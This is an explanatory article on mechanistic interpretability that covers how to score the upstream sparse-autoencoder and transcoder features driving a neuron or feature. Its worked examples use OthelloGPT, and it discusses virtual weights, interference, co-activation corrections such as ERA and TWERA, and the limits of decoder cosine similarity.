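# Explaining a Neuron or Feature Through the Upstream Sparse Autoencoder Features That Drive It

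## Sparse autoencoder features and the graph that connects them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks. One narrow, recurring question is which earlier evidence made a unit in the network active on a given input. For example, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello might contain a unit that raises the score of the move F2. The unit might be active because F2 is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own. A full answer would identify the earlier units that represent those facts, as well as any that counted against the move, and measure how much each contributed.

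Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get interpretable units in earlier layers. An SAE is an auxiliary network that represents the model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Once they have features at every layer, researchers can connect them in a graph and trace it backwards from the neuron or feature they want to explain.

### The residual stream and its neurons

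Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer turns each input token (a piece of a word or, in Othello, a move) into a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other token positions, usually earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the input. These proportions are called the attention pattern. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

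Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding of the input token. Everything that follows leans on this sum. Any linear function of the stream splits into one share per earlier component, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, and so one can trace where a quantity came from. A neuron's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinear function, is just such a linear function. (Transformers also normalise the stream before each component uses it, which is not linear. For a fixed input, though, normalisation amounts to little more than multiplying every share by the same number.)

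The shares from one step of backward tracing can be hard to interpret because they belong to neurons and whole components, and a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. If neuron 212 is active on both surnames and closing brackets, learning that it increased neuron 87's activation explains very little.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in several. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the underlying features did not outnumber the neurons. An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes somewhat special, but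 no operation in the residual stream singles out one axis over another. Meaningful directions there could point anywhere, so researchers have to search for them.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE finds candidate directions by learning to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few pieces. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives the standard form in three steps:

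$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \text{Act}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a pre-activation $z_i$ for every feature $i$, and there are usually more features than $x$ has dimensions. A selection rule, Act, then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and the decoder combines the remaining values into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector, the direction it reads from, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to. The $b$ terms are constant offsets.

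Three selection rules are in common use:

- ReLU: $a_i = \max(z_i, 0)$.
- JumpReLU: $a_i = z_i$ if $z_i$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, learned separately for each feature, and $0$ otherwise.
- TopK: $a_i = \max(z_i, 0)$ if $z_i$ is among the $k$ largest pre-activations, and $0$ otherwise.

Suppose four features have pre-activations of 3, 1, 0.4 and −2. ReLU keeps the first three. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the 3 and the 1, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 3.

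ReLU alone does not make activations sparse enough, so the training objective for a ReLU autoencoder adds a penalty on their total size to the squared reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how this penalty also shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that should be large. TopK fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. JumpReLU leaves values above its threshold unchanged, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for a set of SAEs on a Qwen3 model.

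Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, but under TopK a feature can become inactive because other features' pre-activations rose, even if its own did not change. Tracing the source of a TopK feature's pre-activation therefore only partly explains why the feature was active.

Any graph built from SAE features also inherits their flaws. One flaw is that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's loss rose to what they would expect from a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The features also come without labels. A person or another model has to guess each feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it most, and the guess can easily be too broad, so a graph can mislead even when all its connections are right. Gao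 and colleagues recall a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still earned a high score on an automated measure.

### Transcoders

SAEs describe the activity at one place in the network, but not how it produces the activity at the next. That relationship is hard to describe across an MLP because an SAE feature is typically a dense combination of many neurons, so a feature before the MLP affects one after it through all of those neurons and their nonlinear functions. One can measure the strength of this connection on a given input, but it may differ on another.

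Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use surnames to illustrate the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP helped activate a feature after it. That experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active on some inputs where the later one is not. Averaging over many inputs loses the information about each one.

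Their remedy is the transcoder, which has the same parts as an SAE and a different target. An SAE receives $x$ and tries to return $x$. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and tries to return that MLP's output, again with few active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, and the second term is the sparsity penalty. A transcoder feature's encoder vector reads from the stream before the MLP, and its decoder vector writes into the stream after it. The feature spans the MLP, and its own threshold is the only nonlinear step left. The direct path from a transcoder feature in one layer to one in a later layer involves only addition. The connection therefore factors into a part that depends only on the weights and a part that depends on the input, which is the earlier feature's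 activation.

Transcoder features seem no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

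However, a transcoder may compute its output differently from the MLP it replaces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well as the one in their own layer. They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with the transcoder's reconstruction. The largest version matched the original model's top next-token prediction on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident, but the replacement was still far from an exact copy.

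### Nodes and edges

The graph's nodes are the token embeddings at one end, the logits at the other, and the features in between. An ordinary neuron can also be a node. A directed edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output can enter the second node's input. Upstream means earlier in the model's computation, and downstream means later. An upstream feature may be at the same token position as the node it affects, or at an earlier position from which an attention head carries its output forward. Barez and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour.

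Each edge has a number, which can be computed from the weights alone. It then measures how well the upstream decoder vector lines up with the downstream encoder vector, and is the same for every input. If the calculation also includes the upstream feature's activation, the number is that feature's contribution on a particular input.

Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on the prompt, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. A feature's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges. However, the graph shows what an attention head moved from one position to another but not why it attended there, so information that matters a good deal to the model can be missing from the edges. In one of their examples, the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt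 has already supplied the N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that its main effect is on the attention patterns.

### OthelloGPT

An explanation of a language model's feature is hard to judge because nobody has a complete list of the facts the feature should depend on. The rules of Othello provide such a list. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose one or more opposing discs in a straight line, whether horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour. Whether F2 is a legal move therefore depends on F2 being empty and on the contents of the lines that lead away from it.

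Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was trained to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or the board. It had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

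Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model with probes, classifiers that predict the state of a square from the model's activations. A linear probe, which can only compare the activations with fixed directions, never got its error rate below 20% when classifying squares as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe got the error down to 1.7%. The model evidently represented the board, though apparently not in a simple form.

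Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board when they labelled pieces as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both sides, and a position with every colour swapped has the same legal moves for the other player. A direction for "mine" therefore represents black on one turn and white on the next, which is about the worst case for a linear probe trained to detect "black". Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75% with the old ones.

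A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activations. If the model uses the "mine", "theirs" and "empty" directions, adding one of them to the stream should change the predicted moves to those legal on the altered board. Measured against those legal moves, the model's top predictions averaged 2.7 errors without an edit and 0.10 after an edit that flipped a disc's colour. This is good evidence that the model's computation uses these directions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later tested seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven induce the board layout.

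Single neurons in such models can also be interpretable. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a layer 5 neuron whose input weights seem to match a blank square followed by "theirs" and then "mine" along a diagonal. A blog post, *othello gpt 0* (2025), examines a counterpart to the F2 example in a smaller model for a 6×6 board. One neuron in that model has input weights that align with F2 being empty, F3 theirs and F4 mine, and its output weights raise the logit for F2.

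However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the midpoint of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the correct board does. They suggest that simpler circuits may suffice once few squares are empty. An explanation based on board features can be accurate and still miss another way the model reaches the same prediction.

### Two things called a decision tree

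A full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues count on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. One way to reduce the graph is to start from a single node, keep only the upstream features with the highest scores, repeat this for each of those features, and stop at the token embeddings or sooner. The result is a relevance tree. A node for "F2 is legal" might have the branches "F2 empty", "F3 theirs" and "F4 mine", plus "F2 occupied" with a negative score. The reader weighs all the branches together as evidence for and against the node.

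In statistics and machine learning, a decision tree is a sequence of yes/no tests that an algorithm learns from data. A tree fitted to recorded activations predicts when a neuron or feature is active. The first test might be whether F2 is empty. If it isn't, the tree predicts that the neuron is inactive, and testing stops. If it is, the next test is on F3. Each input follows only one path through the tree, which ends in a prediction.

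Relevance trees and fitted decision trees can mislead in different ways. A relevance tree comes from the network's own connections, but a strong connection may make no difference in practice, and the discarded branches may matter when added together. A fitted decision tree can predict a neuron perfectly from facts that only correlate with those the network uses.

The exploratory forum post that combined relevance scores with pruned trees in a small Othello model uses "decision tree" to mean the relevance tree. These trees contain no yes/no tests, and their branches are chosen by score without being fitted to data.

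## Scoring upstream features from the weights alone

Building a relevance tree requires a score for every upstream feature, and the score that takes the least compute requires no data. It comes from writing a downstream feature's pre-activation as a sum, then dropping the parts that vary with the input.

### Deriving the score

Call the downstream feature $f$ and let $f_e$ be its encoder vector. Suppose that the residual stream, at the point where $f$ reads it, is a sum of active upstream features plus an error:

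$$x = \sum_u a_u\,u_d + \varepsilon .$$

Here $a_u$ is the activation of upstream feature $u$, $u_d$ is its decoder vector, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAEs or transcoders failed to reconstruct. The dot product of $x$ with $f_e$, plus $f$'s bias $b_f$, is the pre-activation:

$$z_f = f_e \cdot x + b_f = \sum_u a_u\,(f_e \cdot u_d) + f_e \cdot \varepsilon + b_f .$$

(The decoders' constant offsets only add to the bias.) Each term in the sum is one upstream feature's contribution. The activation $a_u$ depends on the input, but $f_e \cdot u_d$ is fixed once training is over. Dropping $a_u$ leaves the weight relevance:

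$$R(f,u) = f_e \cdot u_d .$$

When $u$ is active, it raises $f$'s pre-activation if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. The inputs of an ordinary neuron can be scored the same way, with the neuron's input weights in place of $f_e$.

Dunefsky and colleagues call $f_e \cdot u_d$ the input-invariant factor. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight because it acts like a weight between two features, though the network doesn't store it. Their cross-layer features each have a separate decoder vector for each later MLP, so the researchers sum the decoder vectors that write to the residual stream between the two features before taking the dot product.

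The exploratory forum post on the small Othello model equates its score with a "pullback" from earlier work. Pulling a function back through a map means applying the map first and then the function. Here the map is the upstream decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which turns feature activations into a vector in the stream, and the function is the dot product with $f_e$. The combined function takes the upstream activations as input, and its coefficients are the entries of $W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} f_e$. Entry $u$ is $f_e \cdot u_d$, so one matrix multiplication scores every feature in an upstream transcoder.

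Dunefsky and colleagues do the same with the model's token embedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They call this set of scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The weights alone suggested a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

The forum post also divides both vectors by their lengths, which turns $R$ into a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Only dividing by the length of $u_d$ can change the order of $f$'s upstream features. This division is useful because doubling a ReLU feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder weights and bias doubles the raw score without changing the transcoder's output. The drawback is that a feature that typically adds a long vector to the stream scores no higher than one that adds a short vector in the same direction.

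### An example with four upstream features

Let $f$ be a feature for "A1 is legal" with encoder vector $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$, and let the decoder vectors of four upstream features be the four coordinate axes:

- P is active when a line of discs that A1 would flank runs down the column, and has decoder vector $(1,0,0,0)$.
- Q is active when such a line runs along the row, and has decoder vector $(0,1,0,0)$.
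- O is active when A1 is occupied, and has decoder vector $(0,0,1,0)$.
- N is never active in real games, and has decoder vector $(0,0,0,1)$.

All five vectors have length 1, so normalising them makes no difference. The scores are 0.5 for P, Q and N, and −0.5 for O.

The scores make sense for the first three features. Suppose $f$ has a bias of −0.5 and the usual activation of an upstream feature is 2. If only P is active, the pre-activation is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $f$ is active. If A1 is also occupied, O subtracts 1, the pre-activation falls to −0.5, and $f$ is inactive. But N's score is as high as P's, even though N has nothing to do with whether A1 is legal in any game.

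### Attention and LayerNorm

The formula so far covers a feature that reads the stream directly. The forum post's graph also has nodes for attention outputs and normalised activations, and these need their own scores.

An attention head multiplies its input at each position by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the value vectors, and the attention pattern supplies the weights. Write $A_{ts}$ for the weight on position $s$. An upstream feature $u$ that is active at $s$ then contributes

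$$A_{ts}\,a_u\,\bigl(f_e \cdot u_d W_V\bigr)$$

to the pre-activation of an attention feature $f$ at $t$. Dropping $A_{ts}$ and $a_u$ would leave $f_e \cdot u_d W_V$, but the forum post uses $f$'s decoder vector and scores $u$ by $f_d \cdot u_d W_V$. The reasoning is that the head's output is a combination of value vectors, so the upstream decoder vectors, once projected through $W_V$, should be the pieces that make up $f_d$.

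That quantity measures whether $u$ pushes the head's output in the direction $f$ writes to, which is not quite the same as whether $u$ activates $f$. The two agree only to the extent that $f$'s encoder vector $f_e$ and decoder vector $f_d$ point the same way. They often do. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports high alignment between encoder and decoder vectors in the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. But *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that an SAE can cope with overlapping features by letting its encoder differ from its decoder, so the difference may matter most where features overlap most. The forum post's attention scores are best treated as a rough guide.

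The head's output matrix $W_O$ maps the attention output back into the residual stream before any later node receives it. The score for an upstream attention feature is therefore $f_e \cdot u_d W_O$.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Ameisen and colleagues can fix the standard deviation because they study one prompt at a time, but a score meant to apply to every input has no prompt to take it from. In the forum post, each LayerNorm therefore has a transcoder trained to predict the normalised vector from the unnormalised one. The candidate upstream features for an MLP or attention node come only from the LayerNorm just before it, while those for a LayerNorm node come from every earlier node except other LayerNorm nodes. The post reports an impression that features in different layers lined up better with LayerNorm transcoders, but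 makes no strong claim that these transcoders help or even make sense. The transcoders also add an approximation and a threshold between any two MLP features.

Dunefsky and colleagues connect a transcoder feature directly to features at an earlier position, without using attention nodes. For each head, they combine $W_V$ and $W_O$ into one matrix and pull the downstream encoder vector back through it. This keeps the whole path linear for a given attention pattern.

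| Downstream node | Upstream node | Weight relevance | Contribution on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP feature | LayerNorm feature | $f_e \cdot u_d$ | $a_u\,(f_e \cdot u_d)$ |
| LayerNorm feature | MLP feature | $f_e \cdot u_d$ | $a_u\,(f_e \cdot u_d)$ |
| LayerNorm feature | Attention feature | $f_e \cdot u_d W_O$ | $a_u\,(f_e \cdot u_d W_O)$ |
| Attention feature | LayerNorm feature | $f_d \cdot u_d W_V$ | $A_{ts}\,a_u\,(f_e \cdot u_d W_V)$ |

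### What the scores omit

All of these scores omit $a_u$, so they don't reflect how often or how strongly an upstream feature is active. Two features with the same decoder vector get the same score even if one is active in half of all games and the other in one game in a million.

The scores also omit the bias and the threshold, which determine how the evidence combines. In the example, P or Q alone was enough to activate $f$ when the bias was −0.5. With a bias of −1.5, either one alone gives a pre-activation of −0.5, and $f$ is active only when P and Q are active together. This changes $f$ from a detector of "P or Q" to a detector of "P and Q" without changing any weight relevance. Someone who reads only the scores can't tell whether the branches of a tree are alternatives or are required together.

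For attention nodes, the score omits the attention pattern. A head might carry $u$'s information effectively from any position it attends to, yet never attend to a position where $u$ is active. All the scores also omit the error $\varepsilon$. If $f_e \cdot \varepsilon$ supplies much of $f$'s pre-activation, then much of the cause lies outside the learned features, and no ranking of those features will identify it.

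Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways one feature can influence another: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. A virtual weight also omits the last two. A tree can recover some of these indirect routes step by step, but each step adds its own omissions.

### Interference

N's score of 0.5 is arithmetically correct. If N were active at 2, it would activate $f$ just as P does. But N is never active, so the connection never affects a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and consider it the main problem with interpreting virtual weights.

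Superposition makes interference hard to avoid, because the features' vectors overlap. In the small Othello model's 128-dimensional stream, the cosine similarity between two randomly oriented vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the largest of a thousand would typically be near 0.3. A trained model's vectors aren't random, but a downstream feature with a thousand upstream candidates could easily have a few fairly high scores by chance.

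Training puts little pressure on overlaps that don't affect the loss. Costa and Tolooshams prove a version of this for a simplified SAE that uses the same vectors to encode and decode. They show that training pushes features that are active together towards right angles, but doesn't do so across the whole dictionary. Their proof covers features within one SAE, but the same reasoning applies between layers. If N is never active, no training example penalises its connection to $f$.

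In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the most strongly connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

Strange-looking connections might still be useful, so *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, measures their effect on the loss. The model is a single-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them. The model still completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly because other paths outweigh this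 weight's effect.

High scores can be right. In the same model, the largest virtual weights of a feature for Chinese text connect it to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights lower the loss. Another feature is active on newline tokens, but its largest positive weights come from token positions, and the weight from the newline token itself is small. The position weights are misleading because information about position also reaches the feature through attention with roughly the opposite effect, so the two together amount to a nearly constant bias. A score for either path alone would make position look important, which is a separate problem from unused connections.

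Ignoring small weights doesn't reliably remove interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to compress many features into few dimensions and recover them, so they knew which connections should exist. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real connections were positive in both of two networks trained from different random starting points, while the networks' interference weights were unrelated. But with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of true connections, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on $R$ could separate them. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, but one counterexample is enough to rule out size alone as a reliable test.

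Olah and colleagues also point out that an interference weight could reasonably be defined either as the difference between the observed weight and the one the model would have had without compression, or as any weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model. Under either definition, interference is a real part of the model, and they mention a hypothesis that such connections are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. N is noise when the question is about ordinary games of Othello, but it might be the answer to a question about what an unusual input could make the model do.

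### Correcting the scores with data

Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce interference. One is to consider only the features that are active in a narrow domain. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of the prompts. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Restricting the features this way would remove N from the example.

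The other is to multiply each virtual weight by statistics about when the two features are active. Their expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

$$\text{ERA}(f,u) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_f > 0)\,a_u\bigr]\,R(f,u),$$

where the average runs over a dataset and $\mathbf{1}(a_f > 0)$ is 1 when $f$ is active and 0 otherwise. Put another way, ERA is the product of the weight relevance, the frequency with which the two features are active together, and $u$'s average activation on those occasions. Costa and Tolooshams arrive at a similar product for the interference between two features in one SAE: the overlap of their decoder vectors, times how often they are active together, times the average product of their activations when they are. The separate factors are worth keeping, since a frequent weak interaction and a rare strong one can have the same total.

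Suppose that in 1,000 Othello positions, the four features have these statistics:

| Feature | $R$ | Positions where it is active together with $f$ | Its mean activation there | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 0.100 |
| Q | 0.5 | 70 | 2 | 0.070 |
| O | −0.5 | 4 | 1 | −0.002 |
| N | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 |

N's score drops to zero and P now scores higher than Q, both of which are improvements. But O's score also falls almost to zero. O suppresses $f$ so strongly that the two are rarely active together, and ERA counts only the cases where both are active. Without O, $f$ would be active on many boards where A1 is already occupied. This is a serious defect in a tree that should show evidence against a prediction as well as for it.

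Ameisen and colleagues also use a target-weighted version, TWERA, in which inputs count for more when $f$ is strongly active:

$$\text{TWERA}(f,u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_f\,a_u]}{\mathbb{E}[a_f]}\,R(f,u).$$

They prefer TWERA because small activations are often polysemantic. Sorting by TWERA made many more of the game-name feature's connections interpretable and kept sensible ones such as "Ultimate frisbee". But they acknowledge that TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. Some extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores too, so besides removing interference, the co-activation statistics can replace the original ranking with one based mostly on which features happen to appear together.

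It is therefore unclear, for any given model, whether the weights still add anything after this correction. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested this in three vision transformers (CLIP, DINO and a model trained with labels). Their score multiplied the virtual weight by how often the two features are active together, ignoring the size of the activations. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the 10 highest-scoring upstream features with their average values and measured classification accuracy. They then did the same with features chosen by the virtual weight alone, by co-activation alone, or at random.

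| Model | No change | Random features | Co-activation alone | Weight alone | Weight × co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained with labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In every model, the combined score found features that mattered more than those found by either part alone. The result is striking for CLIP but less so for DINO, where the combined score beat the weight alone by only 5 points. Removing random features from CLIP changed its accuracy by more than that, 6 points in the wrong direction. Even so, the weights and co-activation evidently each contain information that the other doesn't.

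The single-layer model allows a more direct correction, because the Anthropic researchers could estimate how much each virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities. They call this the weight's effectiveness and regard ERA and TWERA as proxies for it. Sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and put the correct "E" second, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and removing 85% increased it by 0.1.

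Many weights can be removed, but the remaining set is still not simple. Effectiveness varies continuously, with no gap between weights that matter and weights that don't, and some harmful weights are mixed in among the effective ones. For one feature that responds to the ends of French words, the sorting moved irrelevant Arabic tokens down but left the most harmful weights among the helpful ones. The helpful weights also still outnumber the parameters in the original model. The researchers doubt that a more refined score would help much and expect more from better features.

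### Where the weights alone do well

Connections to tokens and attention heads are the easiest to interpret without data. Liu and Deng studied them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each SAE feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings to find which input tokens activate the feature, and its decoder vector with the unembedding to find which output tokens it promotes. They called a feature "semantic" if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

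On average across layers, 24.0% and 25.6% of the features in the two Gemma models passed the output test, with the highest shares in the early and late layers. In Llama, almost no early features passed, but over half did in the final layer. The pattern reversed when features were judged by their input tokens. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings, because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, while Llama uses two. A feature may therefore look meaningless from its decoder vector but have an obvious meaning from its encoder vector.

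To check the output scores, they set 100 semantic features per layer to zero, each on the prompt that activates it most, and compared each with a non-semantic feature of similar size in the same place. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token, which the method had predicted from the weights alone. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. These differences are large, though the conditions were favourable because each feature was tested at its most active.

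Liu and Deng also scored features' effect on attention patterns, which the weight relevance omits. A head's attention depends on how a query vector at one position compares with a key vector at another. They projected each feature's decoder vector through the next layer's query and key matrices to score every pair of features, one as the query and the other as the key. Removing features that stood out by these scores affected attention, with a median effect at least 43 times that of a matched feature on the query side and at least 9 times on the key side. So weights can help explain why a head attends to a position. However, the scores belong to pairs of features, so a relevance tree that scores upstream features one by one cannot include them.

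None of this helps much with a feature in the middle of the network whose causes and effects are other features. About three-quarters of Gemma's features failed Liu and Deng's output test, and for those we have to work out which upstream features matter without an obvious input or output token as a guide.

### Decoder similarity

A common shortcut for connecting features in the middle layers is to compare their decoder vectors. If a feature in layer 7 and a feature in layer 8 write in nearly the same direction, they may well represent the same thing. This decoder cosine similarity is easy to confuse with the weight relevance, which compares the upstream feature's decoder vector with the downstream feature's encoder vector.

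In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut on Pythia-160M. They trained three TopK SAEs, one each on the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples in which a feature from the first SAE and a feature from the second together predict a feature from the third. They collected about 199 million candidate triples from 20 million tokens and filtered them to 262,735.

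For every remaining triple, they found positions where the first two features were both active, removed the MLP feature's contribution, and recalculated the target's activation. They counted an effect as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. That was true of 38,125 triples, or 14.5%.

Among triples in which the MLP feature and the target had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect. But such triples were rare, and connecting features by a threshold of 0.7, or even 0.4, would have missed most of the strong effects. In 88.0% of the triples with a strong effect, neither the stream feature nor the MLP feature reached a similarity of 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4.

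Droste and colleagues conclude that many connections depend on a combination of features, which no comparison of two vectors can capture. Part of the result has simpler explanations. The MLP's output is added to the stream, so removing feature $u$ changes the target's pre-activation by exactly $a_u$ times the weight relevance. Decoder similarity uses the target's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector and omits $a_u$, so a strongly active feature can have a large effect despite a low similarity. The TopK rule can also exaggerate a small change by pushing the target out of the selected set.

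The threshold for a strong effect is also lower than it sounds when the target feature is rare. If a target has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 1, so if it becomes inactive on one of those tokens, its activation changes by about 10 standard deviations. Because the study counts triples, it counts the same MLP feature and target once for every stream feature that accompanies them.

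The combination of features may still matter, especially because stream features help determine which MLP features are active. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the stream feature in 4,096 of the highest-ranked pairs, which strongly affected the MLP feature in 91.9% of them. This connection runs through the MLP's neurons, so a single dot product between SAE features can't measure it.

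The shortcut did better in a check on Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 231,198 filtered triples and found 12,139 strong effects. In 53.6% of these, both similarities were below 0.7, and in 18.9% both were below 0.4. When they ranked triples by the similarity between the MLP feature and the target, instead of applying a fixed threshold, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the strong effects. Ranking by the similarity between the stream feature and the target recovered only 13.8%. Ranking is the more relevant comparison because a relevance tree also keeps the highest-ranked features. Even the better ranking missed nearly a third of the strong effects in this tested subset.

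## Scoring upstream features on a particular input

For a particular input, the upstream activations are available as well as the weights. The contribution of an upstream feature $u$ to a feature $f$ is the weight relevance times $u$'s activation:

$$c(f,u) = a_u\,R(f,u).$$

The contributions, the error and the bias add up to $f$'s pre-activation, so it makes sense to ask what share of it came from a particular upstream feature. Weight relevances alone aren't enough to determine that share.

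In this version of the earlier example, the "A1 is legal" feature has a bias of −1 and there is no reconstruction error. On one board, A1 is empty and would flank a line down the column, so P has an activation of 4 and the other three upstream features are inactive. On a second board, the line is the same but A1 is occupied, and O has an activation of 8.

| | Weight relevance | Activation, first board | Contribution, first board | Activation, second board | Contribution, second board |
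|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| N | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Pre-activation of $f$ | | | 1 | | −3 |

So $f$ is active on the first board and inactive on the second. N contributes nothing on either board, despite having the same weight relevance as P. O has the largest effect on the second board, but ERA gave it a score near zero because ERA counts only inputs on which $f$ is active. We see O's effect only if we ask why $f$ was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues include only active features in their graphs, so their graph for the second board would have no node for $f$.

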